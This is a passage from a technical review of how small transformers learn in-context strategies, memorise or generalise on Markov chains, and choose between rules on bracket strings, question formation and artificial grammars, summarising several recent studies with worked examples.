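
In the independent task without the special token, the model's first-layer heads already copied the right tokens before training, so that run doesn't show that training can find the whole circuit from scratch. Under the hierarchical prior, the Bayes-optimal prediction has no simple formula. D'Angelo and colleagues compared the models with methods that add a constant to the counts and can't use shorter contexts, so the comparison doesn't show how far the models are from the optimum. They also leave open which match weights are optimal under either prior.

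### What Markov chains leave out

In these tasks, swapping any two tokens throughout the data would leave the distribution of sequences unchanged, so a model can't benefit from learning that one token is common or that another usually follows it. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that, in their simplified transformer, idealised training from a symmetric start preserves this symmetry. The model can then compare two tokens only by testing whether they are the same.

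Natural text is different, because "Obama" is likely after "Barack" even if neither word has appeared earlier in the context. The unigram and bigram stages on Markov chains therefore differ from the n-gram stages on natural text: on the chains, the model counts tokens in its context at every stage, while on natural text the early stages reflect frequencies stored in the weights. An explanation of one set of stages doesn't necessarily apply to the other, although their similar order suggests they may be related.

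Edelman and colleagues describe an intermediate design from earlier work. It generates all sequences from one shared chain, except that certain trigger tokens have a continuation that is fixed within each sequence but changes between sequences. A model has to store the shared bigrams and copy from the context, so the two kinds of learning can compete.

The alphabets are also tiny, with only two to five tokens. In sequences of 32 tokens or more, almost every token recurs many times, so the context nearly always contains useful counts. Language models have vocabularies of thousands of tokens, and most words in a passage occur only a few times and vary greatly in how reliably they repeat. When Edelman and colleagues used alphabets of more than three tokens, they had to double the sequence length to 200 to see the unigram stage clearly in the predictions, although the loss had a plateau at either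 length.

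## Varying data diversity to separate memorisation from generalisation

If the training sequences come from a fixed set of K Markov chains, a model can store those chains in its weights, use the context to identify which one generated the sequence, and predict from the stored copy. It can also estimate the transition probabilities from the context alone. Both methods do well on the training chains, but only estimation works on chains outside the set. Researchers therefore train models with different values of K, a measure of data diversity, and test each model on both kinds of chain.

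### Four ways to predict the next state

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, ran this test on chains with ten states. They drew K random tables of transition probabilities before training and kept them fixed, but sampled new sequences from them throughout. The model was a two-layer transformer with an attention block and an MLP in each layer. They compared its predictions with those of four reference predictors. Each predictor either generalises (Gen) or memorises (Mem), and uses counts of either single states (1) or pairs of consecutive states (2).

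A smaller case shows how the four differ. Suppose two training chains, X and Y, have the same two states, A and B. Chain X stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and chain Y with probability 0.2. The context is *A A A B B*.

| Predictor | Method | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Count the states in the context | 0.40 |
| 2-Gen | Count what followed B, adding one to each count | 0.67 |
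| 1-Mem | Identify the chain from the state counts, then use its stored probabilities | 0.55 |
| 2-Mem | Identify the chain from the pairs, then use its stored probabilities | 0.84 |

Both chains visit A and B equally often, so state counts can't distinguish them, and 1-Mem averages their probabilities of staying, 0.9 and 0.2. The four transitions are three stays and one switch, a sequence with probability 0.073 under X and 0.0064 under Y. 2-Mem therefore assigns X a probability of 92%, and its prediction is much closer to the true value of 0.9 than 2-Gen's. But if the sequence came from a new chain that switched half the time, 2-Gen would approach the correct 0.5 as the context grew, while 2-Mem would approach Y's 0.2.

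Early in training, the model's predictions were closest to 1-Gen for nearly every K. What came next depended on the number of chains:

| Number of training chains | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, 1-Mem, 2-Mem |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 2-Mem |
| Above about 7,000 | 1-Gen, 2-Gen |

The change to 2-Gen was abrupt, while the change from 1-Mem to 2-Mem was gradual. In the middle range, the model predicted new chains well for a while, then got worse at them as its training loss kept falling. Researchers call this transient generalisation. Someone who tested such a model at only one checkpoint could conclude that it generalises or that it memorises, depending on which one they chose.

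### The circuit behind each strategy

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues ablated each connection between components in turn and measured how much the output changed.

- **1-Gen:** The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, which gives the state frequencies, and the first MLP turns them into a prediction. The current state has almost no influence.
- **1-Mem:** The first layer computes the same average, but the two MLPs combine it with the current state to retrieve a stored set of transition probabilities.
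- **2-Gen:** This is the statistical induction head, whose first layer attends to the previous state.
- **2-Mem:** The first layer again attends to the previous state, and the first MLP encodes each pair of consecutive states as a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP uses the average and the current state to make a prediction.

The average in the 2-Mem circuit is known as a task vector, because it identifies the chain that the sequence came from. In symbols, the circuit computes

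φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous state, current state)

and then predicts from φ and the latest state. The encoding λ has to be nonlinear. If it only added a vector for the previous state to a vector for the current one, the average would depend on how often each state occurred and would lose the information about pairs.

Replacing the task vector in the model's run on a sequence from chain A with one from a chain B sequence made the model predict with B's probabilities, which confirmed the vector's role. With 64 training chains, the vectors formed separate clusters by chain as training went on. A linear decoder recovered the probability of each training chain from the vectors better than it recovered the transition statistics, so the circuit was mainly identifying a stored chain.

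The two pair-based circuits both start with previous-state attention and differ in the second layer. Detecting previous-state attention is therefore not enough to determine whether the model is memorising or generalising.

### The lower threshold as a race

Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold of about 94 chains by the speed at which circuits form. Suppose that the model's prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions:

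p = θ p_gen + (1 − θ) p_mem

If p_gen gives the correct next state more probability than the memorising circuit does, training increases θ. The generalising circuit's gradient contains the factor θ, and the memorising circuit's gradient contains 1 − θ. The circuit that currently predicts better therefore gets more weight and learns faster, while the other slows down. A small early advantage can determine which circuit the model ends up relying on, even if the slower one would eventually have predicted better.

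Memorisation takes longer as the number of chains, K, increases, but the time 2-Gen takes to form hardly depends on K. Above some threshold K, 2-Gen therefore forms first. As this explanation predicts, runs near the threshold had two distinct outcomes. Each of 64 models trained on 94 chains with different seeds either formed an induction head early or failed to form one within 50,000 steps.

They also directly changed how fast the circuits were learned. Reducing the gradient for previous-state attention slowed the induction circuit without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. The competing circuit at this point, 1-Mem, doesn't use that attention pattern. In another experiment, they gave the second MLP the identity of the chain, which sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold. The gradient change is the cleaner test because supplying the identity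 also removes part of the memorising circuit's task.

The timing of 2-Gen depends on sequence length. Varre and colleagues showed that the gradient vanishes on the plateau before an induction head forms, but only in the limit of very long sequences. Gibson and colleagues calculated the gradient that remains at finite length in a simplified model. On average, a randomly drawn ten-state chain has a 10.8% probability of returning to the state it was in two steps earlier, slightly more than the 10% expected by chance. This produces a small gradient towards attending to the previous state in the first layer. A separate weak correlation favours matching in the second layer.

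Resampling the second-to-last state to remove the tendency to return made previous-state attention grow with the square of training time instead of linearly. The theory also predicts that, when the model makes one prediction per sequence, the time to form the circuit grows as N/log N for sequences of length N. Experiments with plain gradient descent agreed with the theory, but more complex optimisers and position encodings introduced effects that it leaves out.

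### The upper threshold as a storage limit

A model trained on a few thousand chains may generalise for so long that memorisation never appears during the experiment. To estimate the number of chains at which memorisation would stop appearing altogether, Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the onset of 2-Gen until the training loss fell below that of 2-Gen, which requires memorisation. They fitted this time with a curve proportional to (K₂ − K)^−2, where K is the number of chains and K₂ is the upper threshold, and estimated K₂ at about 7,000. According to this curve, going from 1,000 chains to 4,000 would make the generalising period four times as long, and going from 1,000 to 5,500 would make it sixteen times as long.

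They checked the estimate by measuring the fraction of chains that models memorised at different values of K. Extrapolating this fraction to zero gave a threshold of about 5,000. Both estimates are extrapolations, so they support a threshold in the thousands but not a precise value.

Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model of the 2-Mem circuit to find what might limit memorisation. The model received pairs of states directly, encoded them, averaged the encodings into a task vector, and decoded that vector. The number of chains it could usefully memorise grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector until that size approached 100, the number of entries in a ten-state transition table. Removing a hidden layer from the decoder reduced that number tenfold, but adding one to the encoder barely changed it. The bottleneck therefore seems to be turning the task vector into the right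 stored probabilities, which they present as a likely explanation for the limit in the full transformer.

The reduced model can't form an induction head, but it also predicted new chains well when it had enough chains and a large enough task vector. It did this by reading transition statistics from the average. The same circuit layout can therefore memorise or generalise, depending on how diverse the data is and how large its vectors are.

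### Competition, complexity and shared parts

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) had already reported the four phases and the transient generalisation in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, and explained them as a competition between algorithms within one model. Gibson and colleagues reproduced the phases, described the circuits and explained each threshold.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a model would generalise when memorising gives a lower training loss. They explain this by a trade-off between loss and complexity, like the one in the free-energy formula. A general rule is simpler than a list of K tasks, so a learner biased towards simple solutions starts with the rule and switches to the list only after seeing enough data for the list's lower loss to outweigh its complexity.

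They express this as the log-odds of memorising over generalising:

log-odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (C_mem^β − C_gen^β)

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. C is the complexity of each predictor, estimated as the smallest size obtained by compressing its code and data. The model's predictions should then be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

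The team fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs at a time in three settings: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification. The formula also predicted the models' outputs under conditions left out of the fit. Averaged over many variations, the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, R² was 0.97 for regression, and agreement was 0.92 for classification.

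The switch to memorising occurs when the log-odds are zero, at

N* = [ln 2 · (C_mem^β − C_gen^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The exponent is greater than one, so the generalising period grows faster than the ratio inside the brackets. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio would quadruple the period. The measured times grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as predicted, although the last two points departed from the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the departure to their learning-rate schedule.

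The complexity penalty is itself fitted, so it would also reflect anything else that slows memorisation. A close fit therefore doesn't show that a preference for simplicity is the cause. The complexity estimate is also independent of the architecture, and Wurgaft and colleagues identify a crucial limitation in assuming that it has a simple relation to how difficult a predictor is to implement in a transformer.

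Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a case where the two strategies share parts of the model. They reused the image task from the earlier clamping experiments. A two-layer model sees two labelled images and then labels a query image. This time, each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training, so the model could get the query's label from either the context or memory.

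In-context learning appeared first and later faded. A hybrid strategy replaced it, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The model looked among the labels in the context for the one stored in its weights for the query. When the right label was missing from the context, accuracy stayed near chance. A test that removed the matching image but kept its label would have hidden this dependence on context and made the strategy look like ordinary memorisation.

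The second layer hardly changed during the switch and kept copying a label from the context, while the first layer went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Combining the final second layer with first-layer weights from earlier checkpoints reproduced the model's earlier behaviour, except at the very start of training.

The shared layer also helped in-context learning to emerge. Models trained with labels randomised between sequences, so that only in-context learning could work, remained on a long plateau. They learned quickly if they received the trained second layer from the original run. A second layer from a model trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked, but only if it came from a checkpoint between about 10 and 32 million sequences. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, training on the original data no longer produced in-context learning.

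### Results that separate the explanations

All these explanations allow generalisation to come first and memorisation to replace it, so transience alone can't distinguish them. The two outcomes near 94 chains are more informative. A race between circuits predicts both this split and the effect of slowing one circuit. The formula by Wurgaft and colleagues gives the same odds to every run with the same data and number of steps, so it can't predict which seeds will form an induction head. It also doesn't predict the effect of slowing one circuit, although refitting its parameters might accommodate the change.

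The formula may still be a good description where no circuit forms abruptly. Drawing balls from an urn, for example, requires only counts of single items. In the Markov chain experiments, a sudden transition to 2-Gen can turn small differences in timing into different outcomes.

The two accounts also disagree about very diverse data. If storage is the limit, a model trained above the diversity threshold keeps generalising however long it trains. In the loss–complexity account, the wait before memorisation can approach infinity only as the memorising and generalising predictors become almost equally good on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models kept moving slowly towards memorisation at high diversity. This contradicts an earlier report on linear regression by Raventós and colleagues, which claimed that models trained on highly diverse data only move closer to the generalising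 solution.

These results don't rule out a storage limit, since the tasks differ and nobody has shown that the models were above it. Widening the MLP made models memorise more in the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, but both accounts predict this. Long training runs on well over 7,000 chains would be a better test. If the training loss fell below that of 2-Gen, the limit would have to be higher than proposed or not exist.

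If the rival strategy only competed with in-context learning, removing it should make in-context learning easier. In the image task, removing it made in-context learning harder, as expected if the two strategies share parts. But in the Markov task, speeding up memorisation made generalisation less likely. Overlap between circuits may explain the difference. The strategies in the image task share their second layer, while in the Markov task 1-Mem doesn't use the previous-state attention that 2-Gen needs. The later rival, 2-Mem, does use it, so 2-Gen might help 2-Mem to form, but Gibson and colleagues did not test this.

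### Burstiness, rare items and variation

The number of sources is only one aspect of diversity. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning emerged best in data with three properties of natural language: items that occur in bursts, many rare classes, and variation within each class. They also pointed to Zipfian frequencies, which let a model memorise a few common items while leaving a long tail of rare ones.

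Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived how these properties affect an induction circuit. In their two-layer model, a circuit that memorises common pairs forms first. It already answers many queries correctly, so these queries no longer contribute to the gradient for the induction circuit. The remaining gradient is the original one multiplied by

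f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

where f_r is the share of queries with rare tokens, and f_v is the share of common tokens whose continuation differs from the usual one. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.05, the factor is 0.145, so the induction circuit gets about a seventh of the gradient it would otherwise receive.

Burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs b times among many distractors, the gradient is about b times as large. These results assume orthogonal token vectors and interchangeable tokens, and the gradient factor also assumes a large vocabulary and a fully formed memorising circuit. With orthogonal token vectors, stored pairs don't interfere, so the theory can explain delays but not a storage limit.

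Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, varied several properties of a setting where the model could not rely on copying a label from the context, because the query's class might not appear there. Each task assigned its own labels to the same set of classes, and the model had to infer the task from four labelled examples. With three tasks, accuracy plateaued at 30–40% while the model did not use the context, and again at about 75% while it used the labels but not their pairing with the examples. Accuracy reached 100% once the model used whole example–label pairs.

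| Change in the data | Effect on the stages |
|---|---|
| One task instead of several | Accuracy rises in a single stage |
| Fewer classes (32) | Skips the stage that ignores the context |
| More classes (128 or 256) | Skips the stage that uses only labels |
| More variation within classes | Skips the labels-only stage, and at the highest level also the context-free stage |
| More skewed class frequencies | Tends to skip one of the first two stages |
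| More skewed task frequencies | Memorises the most common task first, while other tasks go straight to using whole pairs |

A simplified version with two tasks and k classes partly explains the effect of the number of classes. In this version, a model can reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2/(k − 1) from the labels alone, which is 79% for 8 classes but only 56% for 32, barely above guessing between the two tasks. With many classes, the middle stage therefore has little benefit and may be hard to see. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the effects of variation and skewed class frequencies to the difficulty of memorising the pairs.

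The stages were less visible with two heads per layer, because one head learned to ignore the context while another learned to use it. The stages in the table therefore depend on the architecture as well as the data.

Variation within classes also affects whether in-context learning lasts in the image task. Each class had 20 different images, which made matching the query to an image in the context harder than recalling a fixed label. When Singh and colleagues made the matching context image identical to the query, in-context learning no longer faded. It also persisted in a 12-layer model, although that model hadn't fully lost it by the end of training when the images differed. This fits the loss–complexity account too, since memorising has no advantage if the general method predicts equally well.

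### What counts as memorisation

In the Markov experiments, memorisation means using a stored training chain. Other researchers ask whether a model has memorised a particular string. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compared three definitions for strings from artificial grammars:

- **Recollection-based:** The model's loss on the string is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.2.
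- **Counterfactual:** The loss is lower than that of a model trained for the same time without the string.
- **Contextual:** The loss is lower than the best loss that the model trained without the string ever reaches.

Suppose that the losses on one string are as follows.

| Pass through the training data | Trained with the string | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
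| 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Counterfactual memorisation begins on pass 2, contextual memorisation on pass 4, and recollection-based memorisation on pass 5. When a model is trained without the string, its loss on that string eventually rises because it starts to memorise its other training strings.

The main experiments used Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model much larger than the others in this area. By the recollection-based measure, memorisation of three strings began on passes 6, 10 and 12, with the most frequent string first and the least frequent last. The other two measures gave the reverse order. A frequent string shares more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it and gains less from training on it. The reversal did not occur in every language the team tested.

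The definitions also gave different estimates of how much the model had memorised when it performed best on new strings. In a high-entropy language, the contextual and counterfactual measures classified nearly all training strings as memorised, while a threshold of 0.2 classified none. In a low-entropy language, the same threshold classified almost all of them as memorised. Increasing the training set from 16 to 1,024 strings raised recollection-based memorisation but lowered contextual and counterfactual memorisation.

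Fixed thresholds therefore misclassify predictable text as memorised. The contextual measure can also overcount memorisation. If only one training string illustrates a rule, a model that learns the rule from it will do better on that string than a model trained without it. The measure counts this benefit as memorisation even if the rule also works on new strings.

The result of a counterfactual test also depends on what is left out of the training data. In the Markov experiments, every training sequence is newly sampled, so leaving out a single sequence would barely affect the model, and the test would find almost no memorisation even if the model had stored all its training chains. Leaving out an entire chain would reveal the memorisation. The same problem arises for attention heads that store common multigrams. Removing one document that contains "Chamber of Commerce" would change little,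 because many other documents contain the phrase.

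## Training on brackets and grammars to see which rule is learned

A model that doesn't memorise its training data may still learn the wrong rule, because several general rules can fit the same examples. Researchers study this with formal languages, such as bracket strings and artificial grammars, because they choose the rule that generates the strings and so know the right answer for each one. They can also train a model only on strings where two rules agree, then test it on strings where the rules disagree to see which one it learned.

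### Two rules for the same bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j characters of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- **Equal-Count:** the string is valid if o(n) = c(n).
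- **Nested:** the string is valid if o(n) = c(n) and, at every position j, o(j) ≥ c(j).

| String | o(j) − c(j) at each position | Equal-Count | Nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( ) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Valid | Valid | Training |
| ) ) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| ) ) ( ( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | Valid | Invalid | Test only |

Strings of the third type are common. Among strings with ten opening and ten closing parentheses, only one in 11 nests correctly, so the training data leaves out most strings that are valid under Equal-Count.

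The training set had 200,000 distinct strings of up to 40 parentheses, half of them valid, and each model trained on it five times. The team trained 270 models with one to three layers and about 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. They varied the number of heads, the initial weights, the order of the data and the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks weights towards zero. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same type. The test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting. A model that follows Nested classifies them all as invalid and scores 100%, while one that follows Equal-Count scores 0%.

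### How the models divided

Of the 270 models, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, although only three reached 100%. Another 18 followed a third rule, First-Symbol, which classifies a string as valid if it starts with an opening parenthesis. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing parenthesis.

Li and colleagues take these clusters as evidence that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between, but their data only partly supports this. By their criterion, 53% of the models settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% before training ended. Even counting the 18 First-Symbol models as settled, about 40% did not settle on any of the three rules.

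| What varied | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| Layers | One-layer models learned only Equal-Count or First-Symbol. Two-layer models leaned most towards Nested, and three-layer models varied widely |
| Heads per layer | No significant effect |
| Weight decay | Favoured Equal-Count with one or three layers, but Nested with two |
| Initial weights and data order | About equally important. Changing either one could move the score by more than 90 percentage points |
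| Recurrent network (LSTM) instead of a transformer | Every model scored above 60%, so none learned Equal-Count |

A plausible reason one-layer models failed to learn Nested is that checking nesting takes two steps. A model has to compare the counts at every position and then combine the results, and the second step needs another layer. A single attention layer is enough to compare the two totals, because it can average over the whole string. The need for a second layer doesn't explain why three-layer models learned Nested less often than two-layer ones.

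Weight decay favoured different rules at different model depths, which is hard to explain by a preference for the simplest rule unless simplicity depends on the architecture as well as the rule. The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on both. Since the two rules fit the training data equally well, the free-energy formula implies that training should favour the solution with the lower LLC. *Patterning* uses this prediction to steer models towards one rule with new training data.

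First-Symbol is surprising because it would misclassify half of the invalid training strings. The 18 models must therefore use it only on unfamiliar strings and do something else on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues suggest that First-Symbol comes from a circuit that was useful early in training and later stopped affecting ordinary predictions. In support of this, 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay ended up with First-Symbol, but none of the 60 trained with weight decay did.

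Many other one-layer models also went through a period of scoring near 55%. Some deeper models did too, but their saved checkpoints did not follow First-Symbol, so the score alone does not identify a rule. High scores early in training can also mislead, because models at that stage tended to call every test string invalid, as Nested does. They probably did this because the invalid training strings were more varied. Models that settled on Nested often did so long after they had mastered the ordinary strings, a delay known as structural grokking.

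### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each model's rule without using test strings. They looked for heads whose attention at the end of a string distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all others. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the test. The method missed about a third of the models that scored this well, so a model can follow Nested without a head that clearly makes this distinction.

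Some of these heads helped the model apply the rule they predicted, but others hindered it. When the team made every head attend evenly to all earlier tokens and reran the test, scores fell in models with heads that had attended to the violations in the test strings. Scores rose in models with heads that had attended to the other positions.

On ordinary strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Ablation on familiar data can therefore miss components that matter a lot on unusual inputs. Researchers identified the bracket-closing heads in the two-layer language model by ablation on training texts, so they may have missed such components too.

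### Sentences that favour a hierarchical rule

English questions pose a similar choice between rules. To turn "The dog will chase the cats that can't swim" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. This fits both a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb) and a hierarchical one (move the main clause's auxiliary). But for "The dog that can't swim will bark", the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?", while the linear rule gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?"

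McCoy, Frank and Linzen introduced this test for neural networks in 2018. Later work mostly explained the preference for one rule by the architecture or the training objective. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) looked for the cause in the training sentences instead. They trained six-layer transformers with a vocabulary of 72 tokens, using 50 random seeds for each dataset. The question examples always fitted both rules, but the models also had to copy statements, which the team could choose freely.

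The type of statement largely determined the rule:

- In **right-branching** statements, such as the one about the cats, extra clauses come after the main verb. With only these statements to copy, or none at all, no seed learned the hierarchical rule.
- In **centre-embedded** statements, such as the one about the dog that can't swim, a clause separates the subject from its verb. With only these to copy, models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

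The copied statements contain no questions, so the models must have carried over something about sentence structure. Qin and colleagues explain the effect by which words predict the verb. In a right-branching sentence, the subject comes just before its verb, so a bigram can capture their agreement. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates the subject from its verb, so short n-grams are an inefficient way to capture agreement.

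A second task gave similar results. Four-layer models had to change a verb from past to present tense, so "The dogs near the cat barked" should become "The dogs near the cat bark". A linear rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun gives "barks". When centre-embedded sentences made up 5% of the training data, models from most random seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose to 50%, models from most seeds learned to use the true subject.

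Mixed data made training unstable. Qin and colleagues measured the instability by saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in test accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints. In the question task, every stable run ended at 0% or 100% test accuracy, whatever the mix. When 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, stable runs with different seeds ended at opposite extremes, while other runs kept swinging between them. Accuracy on sentences of the training type stayed perfect throughout, so ordinary validation would have missed both the instability and the differences between seeds.

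The variety of sentence structures also mattered. The team kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 and changed how many distinct syntax trees they contained:

| Distinct syntax trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but the hierarchical rule works only on familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training |
| At least 50 | Stable training, with the hierarchical rule applied to new structures |

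The first row shows that stability doesn't require a general rule. Overall, the results in the table resemble those of the Markov chain experiments, where models also memorised when the data had little variety and the outcome near the threshold depended on the seed.

Li and colleagues later examined 79 models trained on the question task, looking for a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. Of the models with such a head, 76% scored above 50% on sentences where the rules produce different questions, and 85% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head. Ablating these heads left the questions essentially unchanged, so here too the presence of a head could predict which rule a model had learned even though the model didn't need the head to apply it.

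### Dividing the loss among subgrammars

A model might master some parts of a grammar before others. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) studied this in *Unraveling Syntax* using probabilistic context-free grammars, which give each rewriting rule a probability. A subgrammar is a part of the grammar that contains everything the rules can produce from a chosen symbol or group of symbols. For example, arithmetic expressions could form a subgrammar in a grammar for computer programs.

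They prove that the KL divergence between the grammar's distribution P and the model's distribution Q splits into a sum:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ D_A + Σ D_α

The first sum covers the top-level subgrammars A, and the second covers the fixed strings α between them. Each D_A is an average over all contexts in which that subgrammar can begin. Suppose, for example, that every string has the form "let A = B". If the model's divergence is 0.3 nats on A, 0.5 on B and 0.1 on the fixed tokens, the total is 0.9 nats.

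This is because the log-probability of a string is a sum over its tokens, and each token belongs to one of these parts. The same split applies inside each subgrammar, down to those that contain no smaller ones.

Recursion multiplies the loss. Let R be the number of times a symbol S appears in its own expansion. If the model predicts each subgrammar equally well in every context, and each expansion of S contributes C, then

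D(P ‖ Q) = C / (1 − E[R])

In a grammar where S becomes "x" with probability p and "(S and S)" otherwise, E[R] = 2(1 − p). Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the average number of copies of S in a string from 1.25 to 5, and the divergence from 1.25C to 5C.

In the team's small transformers, the divergence decreased for all subgrammars in parallel. The decomposition doesn't guarantee this, because a sum also decreases if its terms shrink one at a time. Schulz and colleagues prove that learning is parallel if a gradient step that improves one subgrammar never makes another worse. They believe their models meet this condition because the models are large relative to the tiny grammars, but they have not tested it.

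The condition rules out interference between subgrammars, but one could still be almost fully learned while another had barely improved. The evidence that they were learned simultaneously therefore comes from the training curves, which cover a small set of hand-designed grammars.

Schulz and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 study by Cagnetta and Wyart, in which transformers learned grammars in stages, using tokens further back as the amount of data grew. Those grammars had no recursion, and the models predicted only the last token of each string. The two results may also be compatible, because a model could improve on every part of a grammar at once while relying on short contexts in each part at first and longer ones later.

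### Pretraining on a subgrammar, and its limits

Researchers can make models start with the simplest part if they don't do so by themselves. Schulz and colleagues trained some models on a subgrammar and then the full grammar, and others on only the full grammar for the same total time. Pretraining on the subgrammar could lower the final loss of two-layer models, even though it left less time for the full grammar, but it did not do so for four-layer models. The pretrained models kept what they had learned about the subgrammar whether it appeared at the start, middle or end of the full strings.

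Pretraining also made the attention layers more alike across runs with different seeds. The team compared 30 seeds using centered kernel alignment, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. In two-layer models with 20 passes of pretraining, the attention layers' average similarity on full-grammar strings rose from 0.249 to 0.303, while the MLP layers became slightly less similar. A shared starting task therefore seems to lead attention towards a more consistent solution, but not necessarily a better one, because attention also became more similar in the four-layer models.

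A model can reach a very low loss without learning the full recursive rule. Schulz and colleagues gave two kinds of long context to a model trained on nested parentheses. The error stayed low when the context grew by adding completed pairs at the same depth, but it rose when the context grew by opening more parentheses, although the correct next-token probabilities were the same in both cases. Deep strings are rare under the grammar, so mistakes on them barely affect the training loss.

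Length causes a similar problem. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* tested models on bracket strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length, and found their accuracy far from optimal. Accuracy improved when the training objective also penalised departures from the balanced attention that the paper's theorem requires. Li and colleagues' results need the same qualification, because their test strings had at most 40 parentheses. A model in the Nested group rejects badly nested strings up to that length, but its rule may not hold for longer ones.

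### Learning broad categories first

A grammar can also contain patterns at several levels of detail. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, tested whether models learn the broad patterns or the detailed ones first. Every string in their artificial language contains one token from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. Each category has 40 tokens, and subcategories restrict which tokens can appear together:

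- M N₁ P₁₁ Q₁₁
- M N₁ P₁₂ Q₁₂
- M N₂ P₂₁ Q₂₁
- M N₂ P₂₂ Q₂₂

N₁ and N₂ have 20 tokens each, and the smallest subcategories have 10. An unrelated token at the start or end of each string prevents the model from relying on fixed positions. Without this token, the grammar produces 320,000 strings. The team used 95% of the data for training.

The models had one layer, one attention head and four numbers in each token's vector. The team trained 100 of them and measured the total probability each assigned to the correct category at the Q position. After P₁₁, for example, they calculated separate totals for all Q tokens, for those in Q₁ (Q₁₁ and Q₁₂ combined) and for those in Q₁₁ alone. The total for Q rose first, followed by Q₁ and then Q₁₁.

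This measure partly determines the order. Q₁₁ is inside Q₁, which is inside Q, so the total for Q₁₁ can never exceed the other two. A model that predicts all Q tokens equally gives totals of 1 for Q, 0.5 for Q₁ and 0.25 for Q₁₁. Still, if a model learned the detailed pattern first, all three totals would rise together, but they did not. At step 15,000, one model's 40 most probable tokens after M, N₁ and P₁₁ were all Q tokens, with the subcategories mixed. In a separate run, the token vectors formed groups for the broad categories by step 24,000, for the middle level by step 69,000 and for the smallest categories by step 134,000.

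One reason for this order is that broad categories are useful more often. They help to predict N, P and Q, while the middle level helps only with P and Q, and the smallest categories only with Q. Broad categories also lower the loss more. Narrowing a prediction from all 170 tokens to 40 lowers it by about 1.4 nats, compared with 0.7 for each later halving. The small vectors probably contribute to this order too, since four numbers per token leave little room for storing particular pairs.

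### Generalising before memorising

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) compared seen and unseen strings built from categories without subcategories. Each string had one token from each of five categories, A to E, in that order, plus an unrelated token from a sixth category at either end. Categories A to E had ten tokens each, which gave 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations, and 50,000 of these appeared in training.

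The measure was the number of bits that a model needs to encode a string, minus the number needed with equal probabilities for all 60 tokens. Three reference values help to interpret it:

| Information used | Bits per string | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 log₂ 60 = 35.44 | 0 |
| The categories and their possible orders | log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 | −14.51 |
| The exact list of training strings | log₂(10⁶) = 19.93 | −15.51 |

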